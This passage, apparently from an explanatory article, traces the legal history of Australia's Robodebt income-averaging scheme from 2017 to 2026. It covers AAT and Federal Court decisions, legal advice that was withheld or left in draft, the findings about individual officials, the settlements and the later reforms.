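People could challenge their debts in the Administrative Appeals Tribunal (AAT), which could set aside a DHS decision. On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, an emeritus professor and AAT member, decided a case about a woman's debt of $7,452. She had no payslips, her income had varied, and she had not worked for some of the period. DHS had gathered no evidence of its own.

Carney held that averaging failed both as evidence and as mathematics. At best, it raised enough doubt about past payments to justify DHS using its powers of inquiry. Centrelink had to prove the debt, and averaging was too uncertain to prove a fortnightly debt to the standard the law requires for a serious finding. The 2017 advice had treated the same kind of doubt as a sufficient basis for raising a debt.

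Other members also set aside debts. One did so because the averaged figures implied "most unlikely and improbable fortnightly earnings". By 19 April DHS staff had counted ten decisions setting aside debts from the online system, although not necessarily all because of averaging. However, an internal DHS brief from January quoted one decision that accepted averaging in some cases where payroll information could not be obtained.

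A DHS lawyer, Aaron Baril, recommended against appealing Carney's March decision, recording that it involved no error of law and no important legal or policy principle. It is hard to see how both could be true, because if Carney had made no legal error, DHS lacked sufficient proof in every other case that rested on an average alone. Elizabeth Bundy, who managed appeals, pointed out that by not appealing a decision, DHS was accepting that it was correct. A colleague worried that leaving another of the decisions uncontested would "open up Pandora's box".

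DHS could comply with each AAT decision and keep using income averaging because the AAT was not a court, and its decisions did not bind DHS or other tribunal members in other cases. The AAT also did not publish decisions at this level, so other recipients were unlikely to know about them. DHS could have appealed to the AAT's higher tier, but it predicted in a case summary that the result would be the same. That was a reason not to appeal, but it would also have been a good reason to stop using the method.

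In September Carney set aside debts of $9,342 against a man who had worked for eight employers. DHS recalculated the debts as Carney directed, arrived at $551.19, and refunded $5,730.81.

In a lecture in Canberra on 20 July, Hanks argued that raising debts by averaging was inconsistent with the legislation, and that DHS could not make recipients prove they owed nothing. He suggested testing the matter in the Federal Court. In the published version he was more cautious, describing "at least a possibility" that the system contradicted the Act. Nine DHS officers, including three general counsel, had registered for the conference. Stipnieks emailed a running account to Musolino, who sent Campbell a summary and remarked that none of the criticisms were new. Campbell wrote "Noted" on the summary. Musolino did not specifically ask anyone to investigate the merits of Hanks's argument.

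### Musolino's advice to Renée Leon

Campbell became secretary of DSS in September 2017, and Renée Leon took over at DHS the following month. Leon's incoming brief cited the Ombudsman's report as reassurance about the calculations. In February 2018 the man with eight employers claimed compensation and said a television programme would interview him. Leon asked whether DHS had made an error.

Musolino replied on 6 March that it had not, and that raising a debt on the basis of averaging was "defensible and reasonable". She acknowledged that such a decision was more vulnerable on review, because evidence from an employer or bank could easily displace the assumption behind it. The advice, which Stipnieks's branch had drafted, did not mention Fiveash's contrary view or the abandoned plan to consult AGS.

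In April Carney published his reasoning in an academic article, and The Guardian reported it. Leon asked for advice on the article and, at her next monthly meeting with Musolino, asked whether they were confident in the Scheme's legal basis. By Leon's account, Musolino said they were, citing a long-standing principle that a decision-maker may rely on the best available evidence. Musolino accepted that she would have said something like this. Evidence must be relevant to the fact being decided, even though officials often have to act on incomplete evidence.

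Leon told the Royal Commission that she first became aware of a possible question about lawfulness that April. The NACC thought this was incorrect, because Musolino had sent her Carney's September decision a month earlier.

### The Clayton Utz draft

In August 2018 Clayton Utz gave DSS a draft advice that found averaging unlawful. DSS left the advice in draft and did not urgently pass it on to DHS. As a result, DHS, which ran the Scheme, was relying on favourable advice from its own lawyers while DSS, which was responsible for the legislation, had unfavourable advice from an outside firm. Campbell was in charge of DSS at the time, but this alone does not show that she knew about the draft. The Royal Commission later recommended rules on leaving legal advice in draft.

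According to Lawyers Weekly's *Compromised in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report*, the Royal Commission considered the advice vital to DHS because it meant the Commonwealth could be taking money unlawfully "on a massive scale". The Commission found that disclosure in August 2018 should have caused DHS to go to the Solicitor-General sooner than it did, a year later. DHS might still have delayed, since it had dropped its own plan to consult AGS in January 2017. But Musolino or Leon would have found it much harder to treat the legal doubts as the opinion of a few outside critics.

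### The findings about individuals

In her sealed chapter, Holmes made findings about the conduct of four officials in 2017 and 2018. The NACC agreed with her about only one of the four.

| Official | Royal Commission | NACC |
|---|---|---|
| Serena Wilson, DSS deputy secretary | Knowingly engaged in conduct intended to mislead the Ombudsman, or that had that effect | Serious corrupt conduct |
| Catherine Halbert, DSS group manager | The same | No corrupt conduct |
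| Annette Musolino, DHS chief counsel | Dishonestly held back advice in 2017 and overstated the case for averaging in 2018 | No corrupt conduct |
| Kathryn Campbell, DHS secretary until September 2017 | Stopped work on legal advice, and later a consultant's report, to keep the Scheme's unlawfulness from the Ombudsman | No corrupt conduct |

The case against Wilson rested on the two replies to the Ombudsman. She had dealt with Golightly in February 2015 and, by her own account, had dropped her objection because Golightly assured her that DHS would not use averaging. By 18 January 2017 she knew that DHS was averaging the income of people who did not respond. The NACC concluded that she must therefore have known it was false to say that DHS had adjusted the plan to meet her department's concerns. It inferred that she feared being blamed if the Ombudsman found the Scheme invalid, because she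 had allowed DSS to accept it without further legal advice.

Wilson's lawyers replied that she had sought legal advice immediately, which someone planning a cover-up would be unlikely to do. They added that other people had drafted the response and that she received hundreds of emails a day. The NACC noted that almost three hours had passed before she approved the March response. Some of its other reasoning is less convincing. It argued that an official who had been deceived would have been outraged and reported it, which is a guess about how a particular person would react. It also gave some weight to a 2016 presentation on the Scheme that Wilson may not have attended. The finding does not seem to need either point, since she approved an account of events that contradicted what she said she knew about them.

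The NACC did not refer Wilson for prosecution either. Her evidence to the NACC, like Withnell's, is inadmissible, and without it a jury could reasonably doubt that she had removed the 2014 advice or knew the explanation was misleading.

Halbert took over the subject three weeks before Christmas 2016 and played no part in DSS's change of position. Her explanation probably came from an email in which Murray Kimber recalled the "revised proposal" that Mark Withnell had presented in February 2015. If so, she believed Withnell's misleading assurance to DSS and passed it on to the Ombudsman two years after he gave it. Halbert admitted that she could not see much difference between the 2014 plan and averaging as a "last resort", but she left the legal question to lawyers. The NACC saw no motive for her to deceive anyone, and thought she had probably never considered whether to send the instructions.

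Musolino said she had believed what she told Leon, and her staff had drafted the written advice in the same terms. She had also recommended a full review in January 2017, which is further evidence that she did not set out to suppress the problem. It is still fair to criticise her for assuring Leon in 2018 that the Scheme was lawful when that review had never taken place.

Jackson said that on 10 January 2017 he told Campbell he had raised with Golightly the legal authority for averaging. Campbell denied this. In the surviving emails, Golightly is the one who discourages external advice, and on 20 January Campbell wrote that automation had to be "in accordance with the law". DHS had engaged PwC for $853,859 to review its compliance processes. Holmes found that Campbell told PwC not to deliver its nearly finished report, and that DHS paid the balance anyway. PwC's proposal had included a question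 about the legal basis of DHS's compliance rules, but its work did not cover the accuracy of averaging. PwC gave the NACC eight documents, none of which recorded an instruction from DHS to abandon the report.

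## 2019 to 2026: the government's own lawyers, the court orders and what followed

By the start of 2019, DHS had still not had to defend averaging before a judge. Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, tried to change that by running cases for two clients. Its *An in-depth look at our robo-debt test case* (2020) describes the cases from the perspective of the lawyers who ran them.

The first client was Madeleine Masterton. In June 2018 DHS raised a debt of $3,725.04 against her for a period several years earlier when she was studying and working part-time. A 10 per cent penalty brought the total to about $4,100. InDaily's *Department ignored legal advice on robodebt* (2022) misprints the figure as $40,000. In February 2019 Masterton asked the Federal Court to declare both the demand and the penalty unlawful. Within a week DHS had cut the debt to $602.87.

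### The AGS advice and the vanishing debt

On 27 March, AGS, which was acting for the Commonwealth, gave DHS a draft advice that Masterton had "good prospects of succeeding" in her argument that averaged PAYG data could not establish a debt. AGS also warned of "wider legal risks" in relying solely on such data for any payment with a fortnightly income test. Bill Shorten, a minister in the next government, later read from the draft in Parliament, citing the Royal Commission's Exhibit 2-1731, in an exchange published as Alison Byrnes' *Question without notice* (2023).

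This was a separate document from the Clayton Utz draft, so each department now had its own unfinished advice against averaging.

DHS then recalculated Masterton's debt a second time, without averaging, and found that she owed nothing. The Robodebt Royal Commission's list of hearing exhibits, *Day 34* (2023), includes an options paper for discussion on 1 April, a request for approval to settle, and a "without prejudice" letter from AGS to her lawyers on 12 April. The Commonwealth argued that, without a debt, the court had nothing left to decide. The judge never ruled on this because the court deferred Masterton's case while a second one went ahead. Masterton eventually discontinued her case, and the Commonwealth paid her costs.

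DHS reduced Masterton's debt to zero by accepting the income she had originally declared. Its instructions did not ordinarily allow officers to accept declared income without verifying it, and people who did not sue remained subject to those instructions. Shorten told Parliament that the government had reduced debts to zero after a legal challenge on 76 other occasions.

### The Solicitor-General's opinion

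DHS did not stop averaging in March. It prepared questions for the Solicitor-General and consulted DSS about them in July. A version dated 31 July in the Robodebt Royal Commission's document library includes a note that DHS had amended it after talking to the DSS deputy chief counsel. Lawyers Weekly reported that DHS briefed the Solicitor-General in August, more than four months after the AGS draft.

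The opinion, SG No 15 of 2019, is dated 24 September. According to North Coast Voices (2022), a political blog, the Solicitor-General, Stephen Donaghue, and two barristers, Nicholas Owens and Zoe Maud, wrote the 46-page opinion. It became the Robodebt Royal Commission's first exhibit, *Exhibit 1-0001* (2022).

The main conclusion was that the Commonwealth had no proper legal basis to raise, demand or recover a debt based solely on averaged data. It therefore applied to money DHS was still collecting on old debts as well as to new demands.

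The Solicitor-General also considered what an officer could infer from a recipient's silence. Justin Greggery, counsel assisting the Royal Commission, summarised this part of the opinion at a hearing, in remarks reproduced by North Coast Voices. By his account, a failure to respond was not positive proof of a debt, and a decision-maker could not speculate about the reason for it and then, in Greggery's words rather than Donaghue's, "treat that speculation as evidence of a fact". This reasoning answers the best argument DHS had, that silence is a kind of evidence.

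Greggery said that officers had to look at other sources, such as employer records, before they could justify assuming a debt existed, and that they could not pass that job to the recipient by sending a letter.

The government could also have sought legislation. In June 2019 a departmental brief on Masterton had warned the Minister for Human Services, Stuart Robert, that if the Commonwealth lost, it would have to consider "legislative or revised administrative arrangements". Parliament could have changed the income test or retrospectively validated past debts, but the government chose to change the process rather than ask Parliament to authorise averaging.

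### Eight weeks to an announcement

The government announced the change 56 days after the date of the opinion. The exhibit lists, court documents and Royal Commission findings give the following sequence:

| Date in 2019 | Event |
|---|---|
| 24 September | The Solicitor-General gives the opinion |
| 3 October | Renée Leon, the DHS secretary, is due to meet Kathryn Campbell, the DSS secretary |
| Early November | DSS receives the opinion, about six weeks after DHS |
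| 7 November | The Commonwealth files agreed facts in the second test case, describing averaging as still in use |
| 8 November | Robert and Leon discuss options |
| 18 November | AGS sends Victoria Legal Aid proposed consent orders |
| 19 November | The government announces that it will no longer raise debts solely by averaging |

Holmes found that DHS should have given the opinion to DSS urgently. The delay is hard to explain, since DSS had helped with the questions.

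On the day of the announcement, the Australian Taxation Office's general counsel, Jonathan Todd, warned the tax commissioner about the legality of debts based solely on averaging, according to HR Career's *Robodebt warning revealed*. The ATO had been diverting people's tax refunds at DHS's request.

### What Robert said

DHS officials briefed Robert in person on 4 July 2019. Tim Ffrench, a DHS lawyer, testified that he took the AGS draft to the meeting, explained the difficulties it raised, and said DHS was therefore seeking the Solicitor-General's opinion. His account is disputed, and he kept no record of the meeting. These details come from extracts of the Royal Commission's report copied by North Coast Voices. Ffrench thought this might have been when Robert remarked that legal advice was merely an opinion until a court declared the law. That is true, but the Commonwealth had just argued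 that the court had nothing to decide in Masterton's case.

Robert told the Royal Commission that he left the July meeting with a "strong personal view" that averaged tax data alone could not support a debt (InDaily, *Morrison Govt minister denies dismissing advice that robodebt was illegal*, 2023). He continued to defend the Scheme in public. On 31 July he said that a review had confirmed the debt in 99.2 per cent of cases in which people could not explain their income. On 17 September, a week before the date of the opinion, he gave a different basis for the same figure, saying that only 0.8 per cent of decisions had been overturned on appeal.

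When the Royal Commission tried to reproduce the number, it could get as low as 0.8 per cent only by counting debts changed by the Administrative Appeals Tribunal and ignoring those DHS had revised itself, which made up about 16 per cent of debts raised. The Commission called the July statement untrue and the September one misleading at best. Even 16 per cent is not a reliable error rate, because most people never sought a review. Victoria Legal Aid, citing DHS figures, put the share of debts that received a formal internal review at 1.1 per cent.

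Robert argued that he had only a personal opinion, which might be wrong, and that he was responsible for "holding the cabinet line" until the Solicitor-General advised. Collective responsibility requires ministers to support government policy in public, but it did not require Robert to vouch for the accuracy of the debts with a statistic. Holmes similarly wrote, in a passage quoted by the Goulburn Post, that nothing compels ministers to make statements they know or have good reason to suspect are untrue.

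Robert also said he had worked hard to get the legal advice and close the Scheme down. The Royal Commission accepted only part of that account. It found that the evidence was strongly against Robert having told Leon on 7 or 8 November to stop averaging, and that he probably still hoped to save part of the Scheme. Leon was the first to take steps to end the Scheme.

### The findings against Leon

The Australian Public Service Commission's *Part A* records that the sealed chapter also went to the heads of relevant agencies. In September 2024 the Public Service Commission announced that Leon had breached the public service code of conduct 13 times. Its findings concerned what she told the Ombudsman about the Scheme's legal position and her failure to act quickly enough on doubts about its lawfulness.

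The dealings with the Ombudsman took place in early 2019, when his office was preparing a second report on the Scheme. The Royal Commission's exhibits include a DHS "comment on legality" and drafts of an email from Leon to the Ombudsman, Michael Manthorpe, in early March. Masterton had already sued by then, but AGS had not yet given its draft advice on her prospects.

Leon replied that she had acted as fast as she could to persuade a government committed to the Scheme. She said she had ordered an end to averaging when ministers delayed, and had lost her job about two weeks later. The Royal Commission's finding that she acted before Robert supports part of her account. It does not address the criticism about the Ombudsman or explain why DSS had to wait six weeks for the opinion. Leon inherited the Scheme and its favourable in-house advice, which seems fair mitigation for the period before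 March 2019 but much less so afterwards.

### *Amato v Commonwealth*

Deanna Amato filed the second test case in June 2019. Victoria Legal Aid's *‘I hope everyone gets the opportunity for justice’* (2019) gives her alleged debt as $2,754. A later article by the service puts it at $3,215.38, which is roughly the amount DHS demanded in March 2018 plus the penalty. DHS waived the $1.48 that remained after it recalculated the debt.

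The Federal Court of Australia's *Statement of Agreed Facts* (2019), filed by the Commonwealth's lawyers, shows the human judgement involved in the original decision. At 8:21 am on 27 February 2018, a compliance officer ran a provisional calculation from Amato's annual earnings of $24,811, or about $950 a fortnight. Three minutes later the officer rang her and left a message. The officer left another message the next morning and decided 53 minutes later to use the averaged figure. Victoria Legal Aid calculated that this figure overstated her income in the relevant fortnights almost fourfold.

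This time, eliminating the debt did not end the case. DHS had given back Amato's tax refund, but she was still claiming interest on it, which probably made it harder to argue that nothing remained in dispute. The court had listed the case for a final hearing in December.

On 27 November Justice Davies made orders to which both sides had agreed. The court declared that the demand for payment was not validly made, because the officer's information could not have satisfied anyone that Amato owed a debt. The notes to the orders, which the parties had drafted in a joint letter, gave the reasoning:

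1. Averaging assumed that Amato had earned her annual income in equal fortnightly amounts.
2. The officer had "no probative material" to support that assumption, meaning nothing that tended to prove it.
3. The officer did have probative material against it, namely the fortnightly income Amato had declared.

The conclusion that she owed a debt was therefore irrational in the legal sense, because no evidence could support it. The penalty failed for a similar reason. Without a debt, DHS had no right to the tax refund, and the Commonwealth agreed to pay legal costs and $92 in interest.

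The third step is important because it treats a recipient's own unverified declaration as evidence, which DHS's instructions did not.

Consent orders bind the parties as any other orders do, but these carry little weight as precedent because Justice Davies did not hear opposing arguments about the law. They dealt with only one debt and did not cancel anyone else's. They also did not determine what officials had known, or prohibit averaging where other evidence shows that a person's income was steady.

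Victoria Legal Aid maintained that *Amato* had established that every debt raised solely from averaged tax data was unlawful. This was right in practice, since the reasoning applied to anyone whose file contained only an annual income total, and the Solicitor-General had already reached the same conclusion. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023) goes further and attributes the end of the Scheme to a Federal Court finding that it was unlawful, but in *Amato* the court made an agreed declaration about one demand, after the government had announced that it would stop relying on averaging alone.

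### Refunds and the class action

In April 2020 DHS, by then renamed Services Australia, was still working out which debts were based on averaging and freezing repayments on them. The government announced refunds the following month. It undertook to extinguish every debt based wholly or partly on averaging and to repay what it had collected, according to the National Anti-Corruption Commission. InDaily's *Robodebt public servants face prosecution after royal commission report* (2023) reported that the government had wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people.

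The law firm Gordon Legal had begun a class action in November 2019 that also sought compensation. The Commonwealth settled it a year later for $112 million, without admitting liability. In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth (No 2)* (2021), Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court approved the settlement and called the Scheme a massive failure of public administration. He thought ministers and senior officials should have seen the flaw in averaging, but found little in the material before him to prove they had known it was unlawful. He considered a blunder more likely than a conspiracy.

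Murphy was assessing a settlement, not giving judgment after a trial, and he wrote before the Royal Commission had obtained the government's internal documents. Holmes had more evidence, and wrote that elements of misfeasance in public office "appear to exist". Misfeasance is a civil wrong that generally requires an official to have known that they were exceeding their powers, or to have been recklessly indifferent to whether they were. Members of the class action used the new evidence to challenge the 2021 settlement. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay them a further $475 million, subject to court approval. Because this was another settlement, it produced no finding about what any official knew.

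### New rules for legal advice

Several of the Royal Commission's recommendations address the points at which legal advice had gone missing. Holmes recommended that every New Policy Proposal include a statement on whether it requires legislative change (recommendation 15.1), and that departments attach any legal advice on that question to the versions they circulate to ministers and other agencies (15.2). Departments would also have to state in the proposal whether AGS had reviewed the advice and agreed with it (15.3).

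If these rules had applied in 2015, Cabinet's Expenditure Review Committee would have seen the 2014 advice, provided DSS had disclosed it. The rules would be less effective if nobody had asked a lawyer, because there would be no advice to attach or for AGS to review. The department would still have to make the statement required by 15.1, but in 2015 DHS was willing to record that no legislation was necessary.

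Recommendations 19.5 and 19.6 of the Royal Commission were that DSS and Services Australia finalise draft legal advice within three months of receiving it, or record their decision not to and the reasons. Under that rule, DSS would have had to finalise the Clayton Utz draft or record why it had not by November 2018, and DHS would have had to do the same with the AGS draft by late June 2019. A lawyer could still record a poor reason for leaving a draft unfinished, but the document would show who made the decision. Recommendation 19.13 would require the two agencies to disclose legal advice to each other where their work overlaps.

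The government accepted all 56 recommendations in November 2023, some only "in principle", meaning it might pursue the same aim differently or needed to consider the matter further. The commonly cited total of 57 also counts Holmes's closing observation that Parliament should repeal the freedom-of-information exemption for Cabinet documents. The government rejected this, arguing that ministers need to debate frankly in private.

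In March 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission reported that the government had implemented the recommendations on the budget process, which would include 15.1 to 15.3, and those on dealing with the Ombudsman. The Commission relied on this in deciding to make no recommendations of its own. Its statement does not cover the rules on draft advice, and the government's acceptance of those in 2023 does not prove that lawyers now follow them. The Cabinet exemption also makes it hard for outsiders to check whether New Policy Proposals comply.

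### Income apportionment

Government documents often describe Robodebt's method as using "apportioned" PAYG data, which makes it easy to confuse with income apportionment. Officials used income apportionment before December 2020 when the period covered by a person's payslip did not match their benefit fortnight. If a payslip showed $700 for 14 days, with seven in one benefit fortnight and seven in the next, the department would count $350 in each, even if the person had worked only in the first week.

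Both methods assume an even flow of earnings. Apportionment started from a payslip for a short, known period, so it usually moved income between neighbouring fortnights, while averaging could move income from one end of the year to the other, including into months when a person had no job. Apportionment was also much older. The Commonwealth Ombudsman reported in 2023 that it had been used since at least 2003 and was unlawful under the rules of the time. Since 7 December 2020, wages have generally counted when the employer pays them, which removes most of the need to work out which days someone earned them.

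The Social Security and Other Legislation Amendment (Technical Changes No. 2) Act 2025 retrospectively validated the apportionment used to calculate the old debts and set up a scheme to pay affected people up to $600. Parliament never passed similar legislation for Robodebt's debts.
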